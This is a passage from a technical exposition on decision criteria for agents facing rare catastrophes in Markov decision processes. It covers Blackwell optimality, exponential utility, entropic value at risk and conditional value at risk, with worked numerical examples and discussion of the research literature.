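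Allamigeon and colleagues nevertheless show that the dependence on M is unavoidable. They minimise costs, so in their hardest case an agent incurs a cost for a small chance of reaching a permanently better state. Reversing the signs gives the worked example with the catastrophe moved to the end of a chain. A risky step leads to the first link with probability 1/M, and each link leads to the next with probability 1/M and otherwise back to normal operation. The threshold interest rate is then at most 1/[(2W − 1)M^(n−1)], which has the same power of M as their general bound.

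Such a chain is like a plant with several layers of protection. Suppose disaster requires three failures on successive steps, each with probability one in 10,000. With a bonus of 0.1 and a loss of 10 per step, the safe action is optimal only for horizons above about ten billion steps. A fourth layer raises this to about 100 trillion. The threshold discount factor moves towards 1 because the plant is actually safer, so agents with longer horizons can accept the bonus.

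A bound of this kind requires a limit on how finely the probabilities can vary. Allamigeon and colleagues remark that probabilities estimated from observed frequencies naturally have a common denominator. A million observations of the risky action give M = 1,000,000. But if the true hazard is one in a trillion, those observations will almost certainly contain no catastrophe, and the estimated hazard will be zero. The bound then applies to a model in which the risky action is harmless.

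### Four ways to compute the policy

Veinott's approach solves a nested sequence of equations in lexical order, first for the gain, then for the bias and then for the later terms. In O'Sullivan and Veinott's version, each stage involves three linear programs, and an MDP with n states needs n + 1 stages, so the two-state example would take nine programs.

The second method, which goes back to Smallwood in 1966, treats the interest rate ρ as a symbol. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg developed it in 1985 into a form of the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, in which the entries are rational functions of ρ. The method starts from a high interest rate, finds how far the rate can fall before another policy becomes optimal, switches to that policy, and continues down to zero. In the worked example it would return "always risky" for ρ above 0.0001 and "always safe" below. This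 is more useful than the Blackwell-optimal policy alone because it shows which horizons each policy suits.

Grand-Clément and Petrik instead choose a discount factor above their bound and solve an ordinary discounted problem. In theory any good discounted solver will work, but ordinary software has trouble when the discount factor is so close to 1. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan tested three standard methods on a deterministic MDP with two states. Value iteration took 0.1 seconds at γ = 0.999 and about half an hour at γ = 0.9999999. Their linear-programming routine gave wrong answers once γ reached 1 − 10⁻⁸. Policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it, failed at γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁷. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it rounds that number to 1, and the matrix I − γP then has no inverse.

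Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan's own method never assigns a number to γ. It runs policy iteration with values stored as rational functions and decides whether to switch actions from the sign of the difference just below γ = 1. Suppose the current policy in the worked example is "always safe". Taking the risky action once changes the value by

b − γεD/(1 − γ) = [b(1 − γ) − γεD] / (1 − γ).

At γ = 1 the numerator is −εD, which is negative, and the denominator is positive just below 1, so the method keeps the safe action. If ε is exactly zero, the factor 1 − γ cancels, leaving b, and the method switches to the risky action. When ε is positive, its size doesn't affect the decision. The method is therefore immune to rounding errors near γ = 1, but its output doesn't show how long the horizon must be for the safe policy to be optimal.

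| Method | Guarantee on computing time | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nested equations | Polynomial in the size of the input | Intricate, with no public implementation known to Grand-Clément and Petrik |
| Linear programming over Laurent series | Finishes, with no known limit on time | Symbolic algebra throughout |
| Reduction to a discounted problem | Polynomial in the size of the input | Discount factors too close to 1 for ordinary arithmetic |
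| Rational functions | Polynomial for deterministic MDPs, subexponential in general | Slow when transitions are random |

Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan's unoptimised program solved deterministic MDPs with up to 100 states in about three minutes. It could take more than an hour to solve a 20-state MDP with random transitions, so the method is not yet practical for most problems in which rare catastrophes matter.

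### Two limits in opposite orders

The symbolic method gives opposite answers for ε = 0 and for any positive ε because Blackwell optimality fixes ε first and only then lets γ approach 1. To see what happens when both change together, let the interest rate be a fixed multiple of the hazard, ρ = κε. The number κ is roughly the average time until catastrophe divided by the agent's horizon. The weighted average that gives the value of "always risky" per step, from the section on average reward, then becomes

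−9 + 10.1κ/(1 + κ).

This depends only on κ, so it stays the same however small ε becomes. "Always safe" is worth 1 on the same scale, and the two are equal at κ = 100.

| κ | Agent's horizon compared with the average time to catastrophe | Always risky, per step | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 times as long | −8.90 | Safe |
| 1 | About the same | −3.95 | Safe |
| 10 | One tenth | 0.18 | Safe |
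| 100 | One hundredth | 1.00 | Tie |
| 1,000 | One thousandth | 1.09 | Risky |

The value of "always risky" depends on which limit is taken first. It is −9 if γ goes to 1 first, because κ falls to zero, and 1.1 if ε goes to zero first, because κ grows without limit. The second limit doesn't change either value. Letting 1 − γ and ε shrink together at suitable rates gives any value in between.

For every positive ε there is a discount factor above which the safe action is optimal, but no single discount factor works for every positive ε. Suppose a manufacturer divides ε by ten with each new model, while the planner doubles the horizon. If κ starts at 10, it rises to 50 with the second model and 250 with the third. The planner switches from the safe action to the risky one at the third model, despite the longer horizon.

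### A constraint that disappears

Avrachenkov and colleagues explain such jumps through linear programming. In the worked example, let x_s and x_r be the shares of discounted time that the agent spends on the safe and risky actions, and x_c the share that it spends in the catastrophe. Finding the best policy from normal operation means maximising

x_s + 1.1x_r − 9x_c

over shares that are not negative, add up to 1 and satisfy

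ρx_c = εx_r.

The last equation determines how much time the agent must spend in the catastrophe for the time it spends on the risky action. If ρ is zero and ε is positive, it becomes x_r = 0, so the risky action can't take up any long-run share of time, and the best possible value is 1. If ε is zero and ρ is positive, it becomes x_c = 0, so the catastrophe takes up no long-run share of time, and the best value is 1.1. If both are zero, it becomes 0 = 0 and places no restriction on the agent.

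Pervozvanskii and Gaitsgori traced singular perturbations to a loss of rank, meaning that some constraints stop being independent at the limiting value. The vanishing equation is an example. Later work, which Avrachenkov and colleagues build on, found that singular perturbations can also arise without a loss of rank, when the constraints at the limit force some variable to be zero in every permitted solution.

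Setting the small number to zero can thus give the wrong program. To find the right one, Avrachenkov and colleagues write the solution as a main part plus a correction proportional to the small number, and keep the constraints on both. In the worked example with ρ = κε, this procedure divides out the common factor ε and recovers κx_c = x_r, which is lost when ε is set to zero. It also explains why the standard average-reward program for MDPs has two unknowns per state, while the discounted program has only the value. The average-reward program also needs the first-order correction, which plays the role of the bias.

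In this example, the order of the two limits matters only if the catastrophe is permanent and the safe action eliminates its risk completely. If recovery is possible, the equation becomes (ρ + q)x_c = εx_r, and the term qx_c remains when ρ and ε are both zero. "Always risky" is then worth 1.1 in the limit, whichever of ρ and ε vanishes first. If the catastrophe is permanent but a background hazard remains even under the safe action, "always risky" is worth −9 in either order.

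### How much caution the criterion justifies

Blackwell optimality gives an agent with γ = 0.99 no reason to refuse the bonus in the worked example. A more patient agent would refuse it, but that is a reason for this agent to refuse only if it ought to be more patient. An agent that weights all dates equally in an endless run does have a reason to refuse, and in the basic example the gain criterion already provides that reason. The continuity objection to gain also applies to Blackwell optimality. If ε were 10⁻³⁰, "always safe" would still be Blackwell-optimal, although only agents with horizons longer than about 10²⁸ steps would choose it.

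Horizons longer than any human life also occur in less artificial problems. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan study a simplified healthcare MDP in which a patient moves through progressively worse states, the last of which is death. Low, medium and high doses of a drug earn rewards of 10, 8 and 6 per step, because stronger treatment is more invasive, but higher doses make recovery more likely. With 15 states, the Blackwell discount factor is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. At one dose a day, the corresponding horizon is about 26 million years. With 25 states, it is about ten million times as long. A doctor could not justify a treatment to a patient on the grounds that it is optimal beyond such a horizon.

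The argument for caution is much stronger when the designer knows a lower limit on ε. If ε is at least one in a billion, the safe action is optimal for every possible value of ε whenever the effective horizon exceeds about ten million steps. At one step per second, this is about 116 days, well within the working life of many machines. The designer can then replace "close enough to 1" with a specific minimum horizon and check whether the agent's horizon exceeds it.

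Safety engineers usually try to establish an upper bound on the probability of failure instead. A proof that ε is at most one in a billion would show that an agent with a horizon shorter than ten million steps should take the bonus. It would not justify the safe action at any particular horizon, because ε could be far lower.

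## Exponential utility over a long run

The criteria so far are risk-neutral, so a catastrophe counts for exactly its expected loss. An agent may also care about the spread of outcomes and give bad ones extra weight. The usual way to model this in MDPs is exponential utility. *Time-inconsistent Risk-sensitive Equilibrium for Countable-stated Markov Decision Processes* (Mei, 2020) traces this approach to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson.

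### The entropic criterion

If Z is the total reward of a run, its entropic value is

U(Z) = −(1/θ) × ln(expected value of e^(−θZ)),

where θ is a positive risk-aversion parameter. The exponential makes low totals weigh heavily, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. U(Z) is therefore the sure amount that the agent likes exactly as much as the gamble. For a coin flip between 0 and 10, it is 3.8 at θ = 0.1, compared with a mean of 5.

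For small θ, the entropic value is close to

mean of Z − (θ/2) × variance of Z.

The approximation gives 3.75 for the coin flip at θ = 0.1. At θ = 1 it gives −7.5, which is below the worst possible outcome, while the true entropic value is 0.69. The approximation is unreliable for large θ and for rare catastrophes, which affect much more than the variance.

Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), in *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control*, give an equivalent formula that makes the treatment of rare events easier to see. U(Z) is the lowest value, over all alternative probabilities, of

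expected Z under the alternative + (1/θ) × relative entropy.

Relative entropy measures how far the alternative probabilities depart from the true ones. In effect, the agent faces an opponent who can change the odds against it but incurs a penalty for each change. The penalty for making an event of probability ε certain is ln(1/ε)/θ.

### One dangerous choice

Suppose an agent faces a loss L with probability ε, once. The sure amount it would pay to avoid the gamble is

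(1/θ) × ln(1 − ε + εe^(θL)).

If θL is small, this is close to the expected loss, εL. The opponent gains by making the loss certain once θL exceeds ln(1/ε), which is about 13.8 for a probability of one in a million. At that probability, the table's loss of 1,000 has an expected value of 0.001.

| θ | θL | Sure payment to avoid the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0017 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.029 |
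| 0.01 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 0.0138 | 13.8 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 309 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 724 |

An agent offered a bonus of 0.1 to take this gamble refuses once θ exceeds about 0.0065, well below the value at which the loss becomes dominant. Making the loss a thousand times rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, raises ln(1/ε) only from 13.8 to 20.7, so a sufficiently risk-averse agent treats the two probabilities almost alike.

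### The largest eigenvalue

Over an endless run, the criterion becomes the limit of U(total reward over n steps)/n, called the long-run value here. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, this value can be computed from a single matrix. For a fixed policy, the matrix's entries are the transition probabilities, each multiplied by e^(−θr), where r is the reward in the state the agent is leaving. The expected exponential after n steps comes from the nth power of this matrix, which grows like Λⁿ, where Λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The long-run value is then −(ln Λ)/θ. Bäuerle and colleagues use the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices without negative entries, to show that Λ is positive.

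In the worked example with a recoverable catastrophe and no background hazard, let rewards be measured relative to safe operation. The risky action then pays b, the safe action 0 and the catastrophe −D. "Always risky" has this matrix:

| | To normal operation | To the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| From normal operation | (1 − ε)e^(−θb) | εe^(−θb) |
| From the catastrophe | qe^(θD) | (1 − q)e^(θD) |

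From normal operation, "always safe" has a long-run value of 0, so "always risky" is worse exactly when Λ exceeds 1. When every entry of a matrix is positive, its largest eigenvalue exceeds each entry on the diagonal. The lower-right entry does not contain ε, and it is at least 1 when

θ ≥ |ln(1 − q)|/D.

With q = 0.01 and D = 10, this threshold is 0.001005. At or above it, the safe action is better for every positive ε. But under the gain criterion, the risky action is better in this variant whenever ε is below one in 10,000.

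Below the threshold, the choice still depends on ε. Let M be the expected value of e^(θ × loss) for one visit to the catastrophe, which is qe^(θD)/[1 − (1 − q)e^(θD)]. Setting Λ to 1 shows that the safe action is better when

ε(M − 1) > e^(θb) − 1.

As θ approaches 0, this turns into the gain condition εD/q > b. As θ approaches the threshold, M grows without limit.

| θ | Agent takes the bonus if ε is below | Long-run value of "always risky" at ε = one in a million |
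|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.099 |
| 0.0005 | 1 in 19,900 | 0.098 |
| 0.0009 | 1 in 95,700 | 0.090 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 2 million | −0.028 |
| 0.0011 | Never | −0.87 |
| 0.002 | Never | −4.97 |
| 0.01 | Never | −8.99 |

### Why long stays matter so much

A visit to the catastrophe lasts 100 steps on average but can last much longer. Each additional step makes a stay 1% less likely and multiplies its weight in the expected exponential by e^(θD). At θ = 0.002, the weight grows by about 2% per step, which more than offsets the falling probability. Runs in which the agent enters the catastrophe early and almost never leaves then determine the result.

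ε drops out because it affects only a one-time penalty on the opponent, and the average of that penalty per step goes to zero in an endless run. The opponent incurs a penalty of ln(1/ε)/θ for getting the agent into the catastrophe and |ln(1 − q)|/θ for each step it keeps the agent there. At θ = 0.002, these penalties are about 6,900 and 5. The agent loses 10 per step in the catastrophe, so the opponent's net gain is about 5 per step, which offsets the entry penalty after about 1,400 steps. If ε were one in a trillion, this would take about 2,800 steps.

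Under exponential utility, the long-run value therefore jumps at ε = 0 even when the catastrophe is recoverable, whereas gain jumps there only when the catastrophe is permanent. In the permanent case, q and the threshold are both 0, so every agent with a positive θ refuses the bonus at every positive ε.

The long-run value can depend on a catastrophe that will never happen again. For example, an agent might start in the catastrophe and take the safe action whenever it is in normal operation. It recovers after 100 steps on average and then stays safe forever, so its gain relative to safe operation is 0. But at θ = 0.002 its long-run value is −4.97, because the criterion gives so much weight to the chance that recovery takes almost the whole run. Bäuerle and colleagues note that a single recurrent class, which is enough for risk-neutral problems, may not be enough for risk-sensitive ones.

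### How stable the best policy is

To exclude such cases, Bäuerle and colleagues make two mixing assumptions, which limit how long the starting state can matter. First, the next-state probabilities for any two state-action pairs must overlap. Second, after some fixed number of steps, any state reachable from one starting state must be reachable from every starting state under the same sequence of decision rules.

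A permanent catastrophe violates the second assumption if the agent can remain in normal operation, because an agent in the catastrophe can never return to normal operation. A recoverable catastrophe without a background hazard also violates it, because under "always safe" an agent that starts in the catastrophe may still be there later, but one that starts in normal operation never enters it. Only a recoverable catastrophe with a background hazard satisfies both assumptions.

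Under these assumptions, the possible values of θ divide into intervals, each with its own optimal stationary policy. If the risk-neutral problem has a single best policy, that policy stays optimal for small enough θ. If several policies tie, however, even a very small positive θ can break the tie. In one example by Bäuerle and colleagues, three actions yield −1, 0 or 1 with a mean of zero. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them, but an agent with any positive θ chooses the one with the smallest spread.

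Their next example has rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. One action has a mean of 1.7 and a 20% chance of yielding 0, while the other has a mean of 1.6 and a 10% chance of yielding 0. The agent prefers the first action until θ reaches about 0.96, then switches to the second. For very large θ, the chance of the worst reward matters most.

### Caution that fades with time

With discounting, the reward at step n is multiplied by γ^n, so the agent's effective risk aversion at that step is θγ^n. Because the agent is effectively less risk-averse about later gambles, the best policy may no longer be stationary.

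In the worked example with γ = 0.99 and a permanent catastrophe, a risky step could cause a loss of 990. The agent refuses the bonus while its effective risk aversion is above about 0.0065. With a starting θ of 0.02, the best plan takes the safe action for about 112 steps and the risky one from then on. Doubling θ adds only about 69 safe steps, so no finite θ makes the best plan permanently safe.

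The three-state example by Bäuerle and colleagues shows the same pattern with lotteries. Every other step, the agent chooses between a 50% chance of winning 8 and a sure payment of 1 plus a 10% chance of winning 8. Any winnings arrive one step after the choice. With θ = 1 and γ = 0.5, always choosing the first option has an entropic value of 1.21, and always choosing the second has a value of 1.53. Choosing the second option once and the first from then on gives the highest possible value, 1.64.

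*Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) extends this to three options, with a prize of 7, γ = 0.95 and θ = 1. In each lottery, the agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of the prize, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and have a 20% chance. It should choose the 20% chance in the first four lotteries and the 80% chance in all later ones. This plan is worth 22.8, while the best stationary policy is worth 21.4.

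Bäuerle and colleagues also prove that there is always an optimal plan that becomes stationary after finitely many steps, a property called ultimate stationarity. Jaquette stated this result in the 1970s, but they found that one inequality in his proof was false as stated and supplied a new proof. They first show that a single stationary policy is optimal for all sufficiently small θ. Since θγ^n falls towards zero, it eventually enters that range. The result needs no mixing assumption but can fail with infinitely many states.

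The final stationary policy is also optimal for a risk-neutral agent with the same discount factor. If several policies have the same mean, the risk-averse agent prefers the one with the lowest second moment, then the highest third moment, and so on. Risk aversion therefore only breaks ties in the distant future, and the agent will eventually take the risky action if a risk-neutral agent would.

Fading caution also makes the agent inconsistent over time. At step 112 of the worked example, its original plan calls for the risky action. If it replans from that step with θ = 0.02, it chooses the safe action for another 112 steps. A controller that follows the original plan will therefore behave differently from one that replans at every step, even with the same θ and γ.

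Mei handles this inconsistency by treating the decision maker at each step as a separate player. In an equilibrium, each player's action is best given what the later players will do. In the worked example, "always safe" is an equilibrium at θ = 0.02, because no single player gains by taking the risky action if all later players act safely. The plan made at step 0, by contrast, uses the safe action for only 112 steps.

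### Blackwell optimality under risk aversion

Blackwell's theorem cannot carry over directly to a risk-averse agent, because such an agent may have no optimal stationary policy at any discount factor close to 1. The proof also fails, because the agent's values are no longer ratios of polynomials in γ and there are infinitely many candidate policies.

Bäuerle and colleagues prove a modified version under their mixing assumptions. For any fixed θ and step n, if γ is close enough to 1, the decision rule that the discounted plan uses at step n is optimal for the long-run risk-averse criterion when the agent uses that rule at every step. How close γ must be depends on n, so the theorem covers any chosen early part of the plan but not its distant future.

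*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* gives a three-state example in which the option with the sure payment has the higher long-run value at θ = 1, about 0.55 compared with 0.35. The paper prints 0.67 for the first figure, but its formula gives 0.55, and the ranking is the same. As γ rises, the agent takes the sure payment for longer before it switches to the gamble. The paper explains that the number of steps before the switch goes either to zero or to infinity as γ approaches 1, depending on which policy the long-run criterion favours.

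The worked example behaves similarly when the catastrophe is recoverable with q = 0.01 and the background hazard is one in ten million. A risk-neutral agent takes the risky action at every discount factor. With θ = 0.002 and an effective horizon of a million steps, a risk-averse agent acts safely for about 700,000 steps, until its effective risk aversion falls to about 0.001. This safe period grows in proportion to the effective horizon, but at any fixed γ the agent eventually switches to the risky action.

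### When rarity and risk aversion grow together

Mei studies a limit in which catastrophes become rarer while the agent becomes more risk-averse. A rare event has probability ε = e^(−p/η), the risk-aversion parameter is θ = 1/η, and η shrinks towards zero. Here p measures how rare the event is, in the same units as the loss. Since ln(1/ε) and θ both grow in proportion to 1/η, the event can remain influential even as its probability vanishes.

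In the limit, the agent would pay L − p to avoid a loss L if L exceeds p, and nothing otherwise. This is already a good approximation when θ = 0.01 and the loss has a probability of one in a million, where p is about 1,382. To avoid a loss of 2,000, the agent would pay about 619, and the limit formula gives 618. To avoid a loss of 1,000, the agent would pay about 2, and the limit formula gives zero.

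Mei illustrates the model with a stock market that moves between bull and bear states. An investor's action can also cause a crisis with probability 2e^(−λ/η), where λ depends on the action. In the limit, the investor assigns the next state the highest of three future costs: the cost in a bull market, the cost in a bear market, and the cost in a crisis minus λ. A risk-neutral investor would ignore the crisis as its probability vanished, but this investor may pay to avoid actions with a low λ.

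In the same limit, the probabilities of moving between bull and bear markets drop out, so a 1% chance of a bear market counts as much as a 99% chance. Mei's limit is therefore better suited to comparing different kinds of rare disaster than to weighing disasters against ordinary risks such as a bear market.

### Total reward and entropic value at risk

Dropping discounting and letting the run end also keeps the agent's caution from fading, because exponential utility then has the same θ at every step. Rewards already collected multiply the exponentials of all the agent's options by the same factor, so they do not affect its choice. If the run is sure to end and the expected exponentials are finite, a stationary policy is optimal.

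Under risk aversion, a 1% chance of stopping at each step is no longer equivalent to discounting with γ = 0.99. With discounting, and with rewards measured relative to safe operation, entering a permanent catastrophe causes a fixed loss of 990. At θ = 0.001, a one-in-a-million risk of that loss is equivalent to a certain loss of only 0.0017. If the run instead stops at random, the mean loss is the same but the actual loss has no upper limit. The expected exponential becomes infinite once θ reaches 0.001005, and the agent then refuses the bonus at every positive ε. Someone who uses a discount factor to represent the chance of stopping should therefore not apply exponential utility to the discounted rewards.

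Entropic value at risk is a related criterion that replaces θ with a tail level α between 0 and 1. It is the highest value, over all positive θ, of

U(Z) − ln(1/α)/θ.

The opponent can now change the probabilities up to a fixed limit on relative entropy, ln(1/α), rather than incurring a penalty for each change. Because the maxima over θ and over policies can be taken in either order, a planner can solve the entropic problem for a range of θ and keep the best result. If some θ attains the maximum, the entropic policy for that θ is optimal, and it can be stationary when the criterion applies to undiscounted total reward.

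The tail level α has no units, so it stays the same if rewards are measured in cents instead of dollars. But the criterion is extremely sensitive to rare losses. For a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000, the entropic value at risk at α = 1% is about −381, while the mean loss in the worst 1% of cases, which is the basis of conditional value at risk, is only 0.1. If the probability falls to one in a trillion, the entropic value at risk is still about −184.

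With random stopping, entropic value at risk also jumps at ε = 0. At α = 1%, "always risky" is worth about −4,600, and making ε a million times smaller hardly changes this, because the opponent can use its budget to create a small chance of an extremely long stay in the catastrophe. "Always safe" is worth 0, so the agent refuses the bonus at every positive ε.

### Choosing θ

A designer who sets θ from the agent's attitude to ordinary gambles can end up with an agent that is extremely cautious over an endless run. At θ = 0.002, an agent would give up about 10 to avoid a coin flip between winning and losing 100, which seems only modestly cautious. But with the same θ, it refuses a permanent stream of bonuses if accepting them carries any chance, however small, of a catastrophe that lasts 100 steps on average.

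For small q, the threshold for θ is close to q/D, the reciprocal of the average loss from one visit. In the worked example, the agent accepts a one-in-a-million risk when θ is 0.0009 but refuses every risk when θ is 0.0011. If the average visit lasted 10,000 steps instead of 100, the threshold would be about a hundred times lower. A designer therefore needs to know how long catastrophes last to choose θ sensibly, and there is little data on that when catastrophes are rare.

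A value of θ is better supported if the people affected would make the trade-offs it implies in other gambles. Even then, they should compare gambles over the length of the actual run, because the infinite-horizon limit gives weight to stays in the catastrophic state that are longer than any machine would last.

The objection that the agent refuses everything also depends on the background hazard being exactly zero. If the hazard is one in 100,000 and the catastrophe is recoverable with q = 0.01, an agent with θ = 0.002 accepts the bonus when the risky action raises the hazard by less than about 2%. This tolerance falls to about 1.2% at θ = 0.01 but rises to 10.5% at θ = 1, because an extremely risk-averse agent gives so much weight to runs in which catastrophe comes almost at once that delaying it has little value. These preferences are weak, however, since at θ = 0.002 raising the hazard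 by 10% lowers the long-run value by less than a thousandth.

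## Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) expresses risk aversion through the tail level α instead of θ. It is the mean outcome within the worst fraction α of cases, so a designer who sets α to 1% evaluates the agent by its average outcome in the worst 1% of runs. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe it as a gold standard in banking regulation.

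### Two measures of the tail

CVaR builds on a simpler measure, value at risk (VaR), which is the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With 100 equally likely runs and α = 5%, VaR is the fifth-worst result and CVaR is the average of the five worst. Some authors instead state the level as the fraction of outcomes outside the tail, so their CVaR at 0.999 corresponds to α = 0.1%.

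VaR depends on where the tail of worst outcomes begins, but not on how bad the outcomes in that tail are. A catastrophe with a probability below α lies entirely within the tail, so VaR is the same whether the loss is 10 or 10 billion. CVaR averages over the whole tail, so it reflects the size of the loss.

Like the entropic criterion, CVaR can be described using an opponent who changes the probabilities of outcomes. Here the opponent may multiply any outcome's probability by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1, and CVaR is the lowest mean the opponent can force. It equals the ordinary mean at α = 100%, where the opponent can change nothing, and approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches zero. At α = 1%, this opponent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million loss only to one in 10,000, whereas the entropic opponent can make the loss certain if it is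 large enough.

If a catastrophe has probability below α and all other runs have the same total, CVaR equals that total minus 1/α times the catastrophe's expected loss. If the probability is above α, the multiplier is smaller, because catastrophic runs make up the entire worst α fraction.

### A run of 1,000 steps

In the worked example, the catastrophe is permanent, a run lasts 1,000 steps and there is no discounting. "Always safe" earns 1,000. "Always risky" earns 1,100 if nothing goes wrong, but has about a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that reduces the total. The total is about −8,990 if the catastrophe is triggered at the first step and about −3,950 if it is triggered halfway through. The risk of catastrophe lowers the mean by 5.04, to about 1,095.

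| Tail level α | VaR, always risky | CVaR, always risky | Better policy by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,100 | 1,095 | Risky |
| 10% | 1,100 | 1,050 | Risky |
| 5% | 1,100 | 999 | Safe, by a hair |
| 1% | 1,100 | 596 | Safe |
| 0.1% | 1,100 | −3,943 | Safe |
| 0.01% | −7,980 | −8,490 | Safe |

At α = 1%, CVaR multiplies the expected cost of a catastrophe by 100, to 504, which lowers the risky policy's value from 1,100 to 596. The two policies tie at α = 5.04%, and the safe policy ranks higher below that level. Under VaR, the risky policy ranks higher at every level down to 0.1%.

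This tie point is roughly 50 times the chance of a catastrophe during the run, so it rises with the length of the run. At α = 1%, CVaR favours the safe policy only in runs of more than about 200 steps, so an agent that divided its 1,000 steps into ten blocks and considered only the CVaR of the current block would always take the risky action. VaR depends on the length of the run even more abruptly. At α = 1%, the catastrophe has no effect on VaR in runs of up to 10,050 steps, but VaR favours the safe policy in runs of more than about 10,150.

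An agent that maximizes CVaR also accepts some risks of permanent catastrophe in a run of fixed length. If ε were one in a billion, the CVaR of "always risky" at α = 1% would be 1,099.5, and the agent would take the bonus. Unlike gain, CVaR has no jump at ε = 0. However, somebody has to choose α, which sets the multiplier 1/α, and in this example changing α from 4% to 6% changes which policy is better.

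### A plan that the agent later abandons

Static CVaR, the kind used so far, applies to the total reward of a whole run. A policy that maximises it may need to choose actions differently at different times. At α = 1%, the best plan in the example takes the safe action for 900 steps and the risky one for the last 100, when a catastrophe would have little time to do damage. This plan's CVaR is about 1,005.

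An agent that replans halfway through arrives at the same plan here because nothing random happens during the safe steps, but in general replanning can change the plan. Suppose a run begins with a 1% chance of a fault that carries a penalty of 5,000. If there is no fault, only the safe action is available and the agent earns 1,000. After a fault, the agent chooses between "always safe" and "always risky" for 1,000 steps.

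Before the run, the worst 1% of cases are exactly those with a fault, so the CVaR at 1% is the mean total after a fault. This is −5,000 + 1,095 = −3,905 for the risky policy and −4,000 for the safe one, so the agent plans to take the risky action. Once the fault has happened, the agent recalculates the CVaR over the worst 1% of what can still happen. It is now 596 for the risky policy and 1,000 for the safe one, so the agent switches to the safe action.

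Discounted exponential utility leads to the same kind of time inconsistency. If α represents concern about the worst runs as judged at the start, the agent should keep to its plan. If α represents the agent's attitude to whatever it currently faces, it can reasonably change course, but it is then no longer maximising the CVaR of the run.

### Remembering the target

The fault example also shows why static CVaR has no simple Bellman equation. To compute a mean, the agent only needs to know the mean after each possible next state. To compute CVaR, it also needs to know which outcomes are among the worst 1% over the whole run, and this depends on the rewards already collected and on what could have happened instead.

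A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 offers a way round this. CVaR is the highest value, over all possible targets η, of

η − (1/α) × expected shortfall below η.

For a fixed target η, the agent minimises the expected shortfall below it, and expected values have Bellman equations. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott therefore added a variable w to the state, the amount the agent still needs to reach its target. It starts at η and becomes (w − r)/γ after a reward r, where dividing by γ converts the remaining amount to the units of the next step. Some stationary policy that depends on both the original state and w is then optimal, and the planner's last step is to choose the best η.

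In the fault example, an agent that has suffered a fault needs 6,000 more to reach its target of 1,000, but the remaining steps can yield at most 1,100. It will fall short whatever it does, so it minimises the expected shortfall by maximising its mean return, and takes the risky action as planned.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out two practical problems with this method. A learning program gets no feedback until the end of the run, when the shortfall becomes known. In an endless run, the repeated updating of guesses can also converge to a value of zero everywhere, unless the first guess has a very particular form. Their solution is to pay the agent for each change in its shortfall as it happens:

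max(w, 0) − max(w − r, 0).

An agent that is 5 short of its target and collects a reward of 2 is credited with 2, while an agent already past its target gets no credit for collecting more. The optimal policies stay the same, and the updates now converge from any bounded initial guess.

Because w can take any value, the program has to round it to a grid. The error in CVaR is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the grid spacing, divided by α, so a smaller α requires a finer grid to guarantee the same accuracy. In the worked example with γ = 0.99 and α = 1%, guaranteeing an error below 1 would take about 20 million grid points, although the actual error may be much smaller.

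Muni and colleagues tested the method on a 4-by-5 grid that a robot crosses to reach a goal. The penalty is 1 for each move and 10 for each crater, and γ is 0.9. They discretized w into 5,000 points, computed policies for tail levels from near 0 to 100%, and ran each policy 10,000 times. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and between α = 60% and α = 50% it switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. At low α, its CVaR was higher than that of a risk-neutral robot. A version of the method that learned by trial and error found nearly the same policies after about 50,000 training iterations.

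### Tracking the tail level instead

Another line of research adds the current tail level α to the state instead of the remaining target. It uses an exact identity for the CVaR of a given policy, in which the opponent multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor ξ at each step, and the tail level in that state becomes α × ξ. In the fault example, the opponent multiplies the 1% chance of a fault by 100, so the tail level after a fault is 100%. This is why the original plan treats the remaining steps as a risk-neutral agent would.

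Chow and colleagues turned this identity into a planning method in 2015. The method was attractive because a tail level always lies between 0 and 1, while the remaining target can range widely. Many later methods built on it until 2023, when Hau and colleagues published examples in which it returns a suboptimal policy.

To illustrate the problem, suppose α is 50% and a fair coin is flipped. Tails gives a reward of 5. Heads leads to a choice between a certain reward of 3 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10.

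- If the agent takes the sure 3, the worst half of cases averages 3.
- If it gambles, the worst half consists of 0 and 5 in equal parts and averages 2.5.

The best possible CVaR is therefore 3, but the planning method gives about 3.57 because it lets the agent choose a separate action after heads for each tail level that the opponent might assign there. If the opponent makes heads certain, the agent gambles and averages 5. If the opponent leaves heads at 50%, the agent takes the sure 3 and the overall average is 4. The opponent does best by setting the probability of heads to about 71%, which gives the 3.57. The agent actually makes only one choice after heads, and the opponent can pick the worst probability for that choice.

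Godbout and Durand prove that the method's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, and they derive consistency conditions under which the two are equal. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy based on the state and the tail level is optimal for every starting α, so a better algorithm for finding such a policy cannot solve the problem. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. Their results cover deterministic policies and runs of finite length. The method of Muni and colleagues can still handle every α in one computation because it stores targets, and changing α only requires changing the starting target.

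### Applying CVaR at every step

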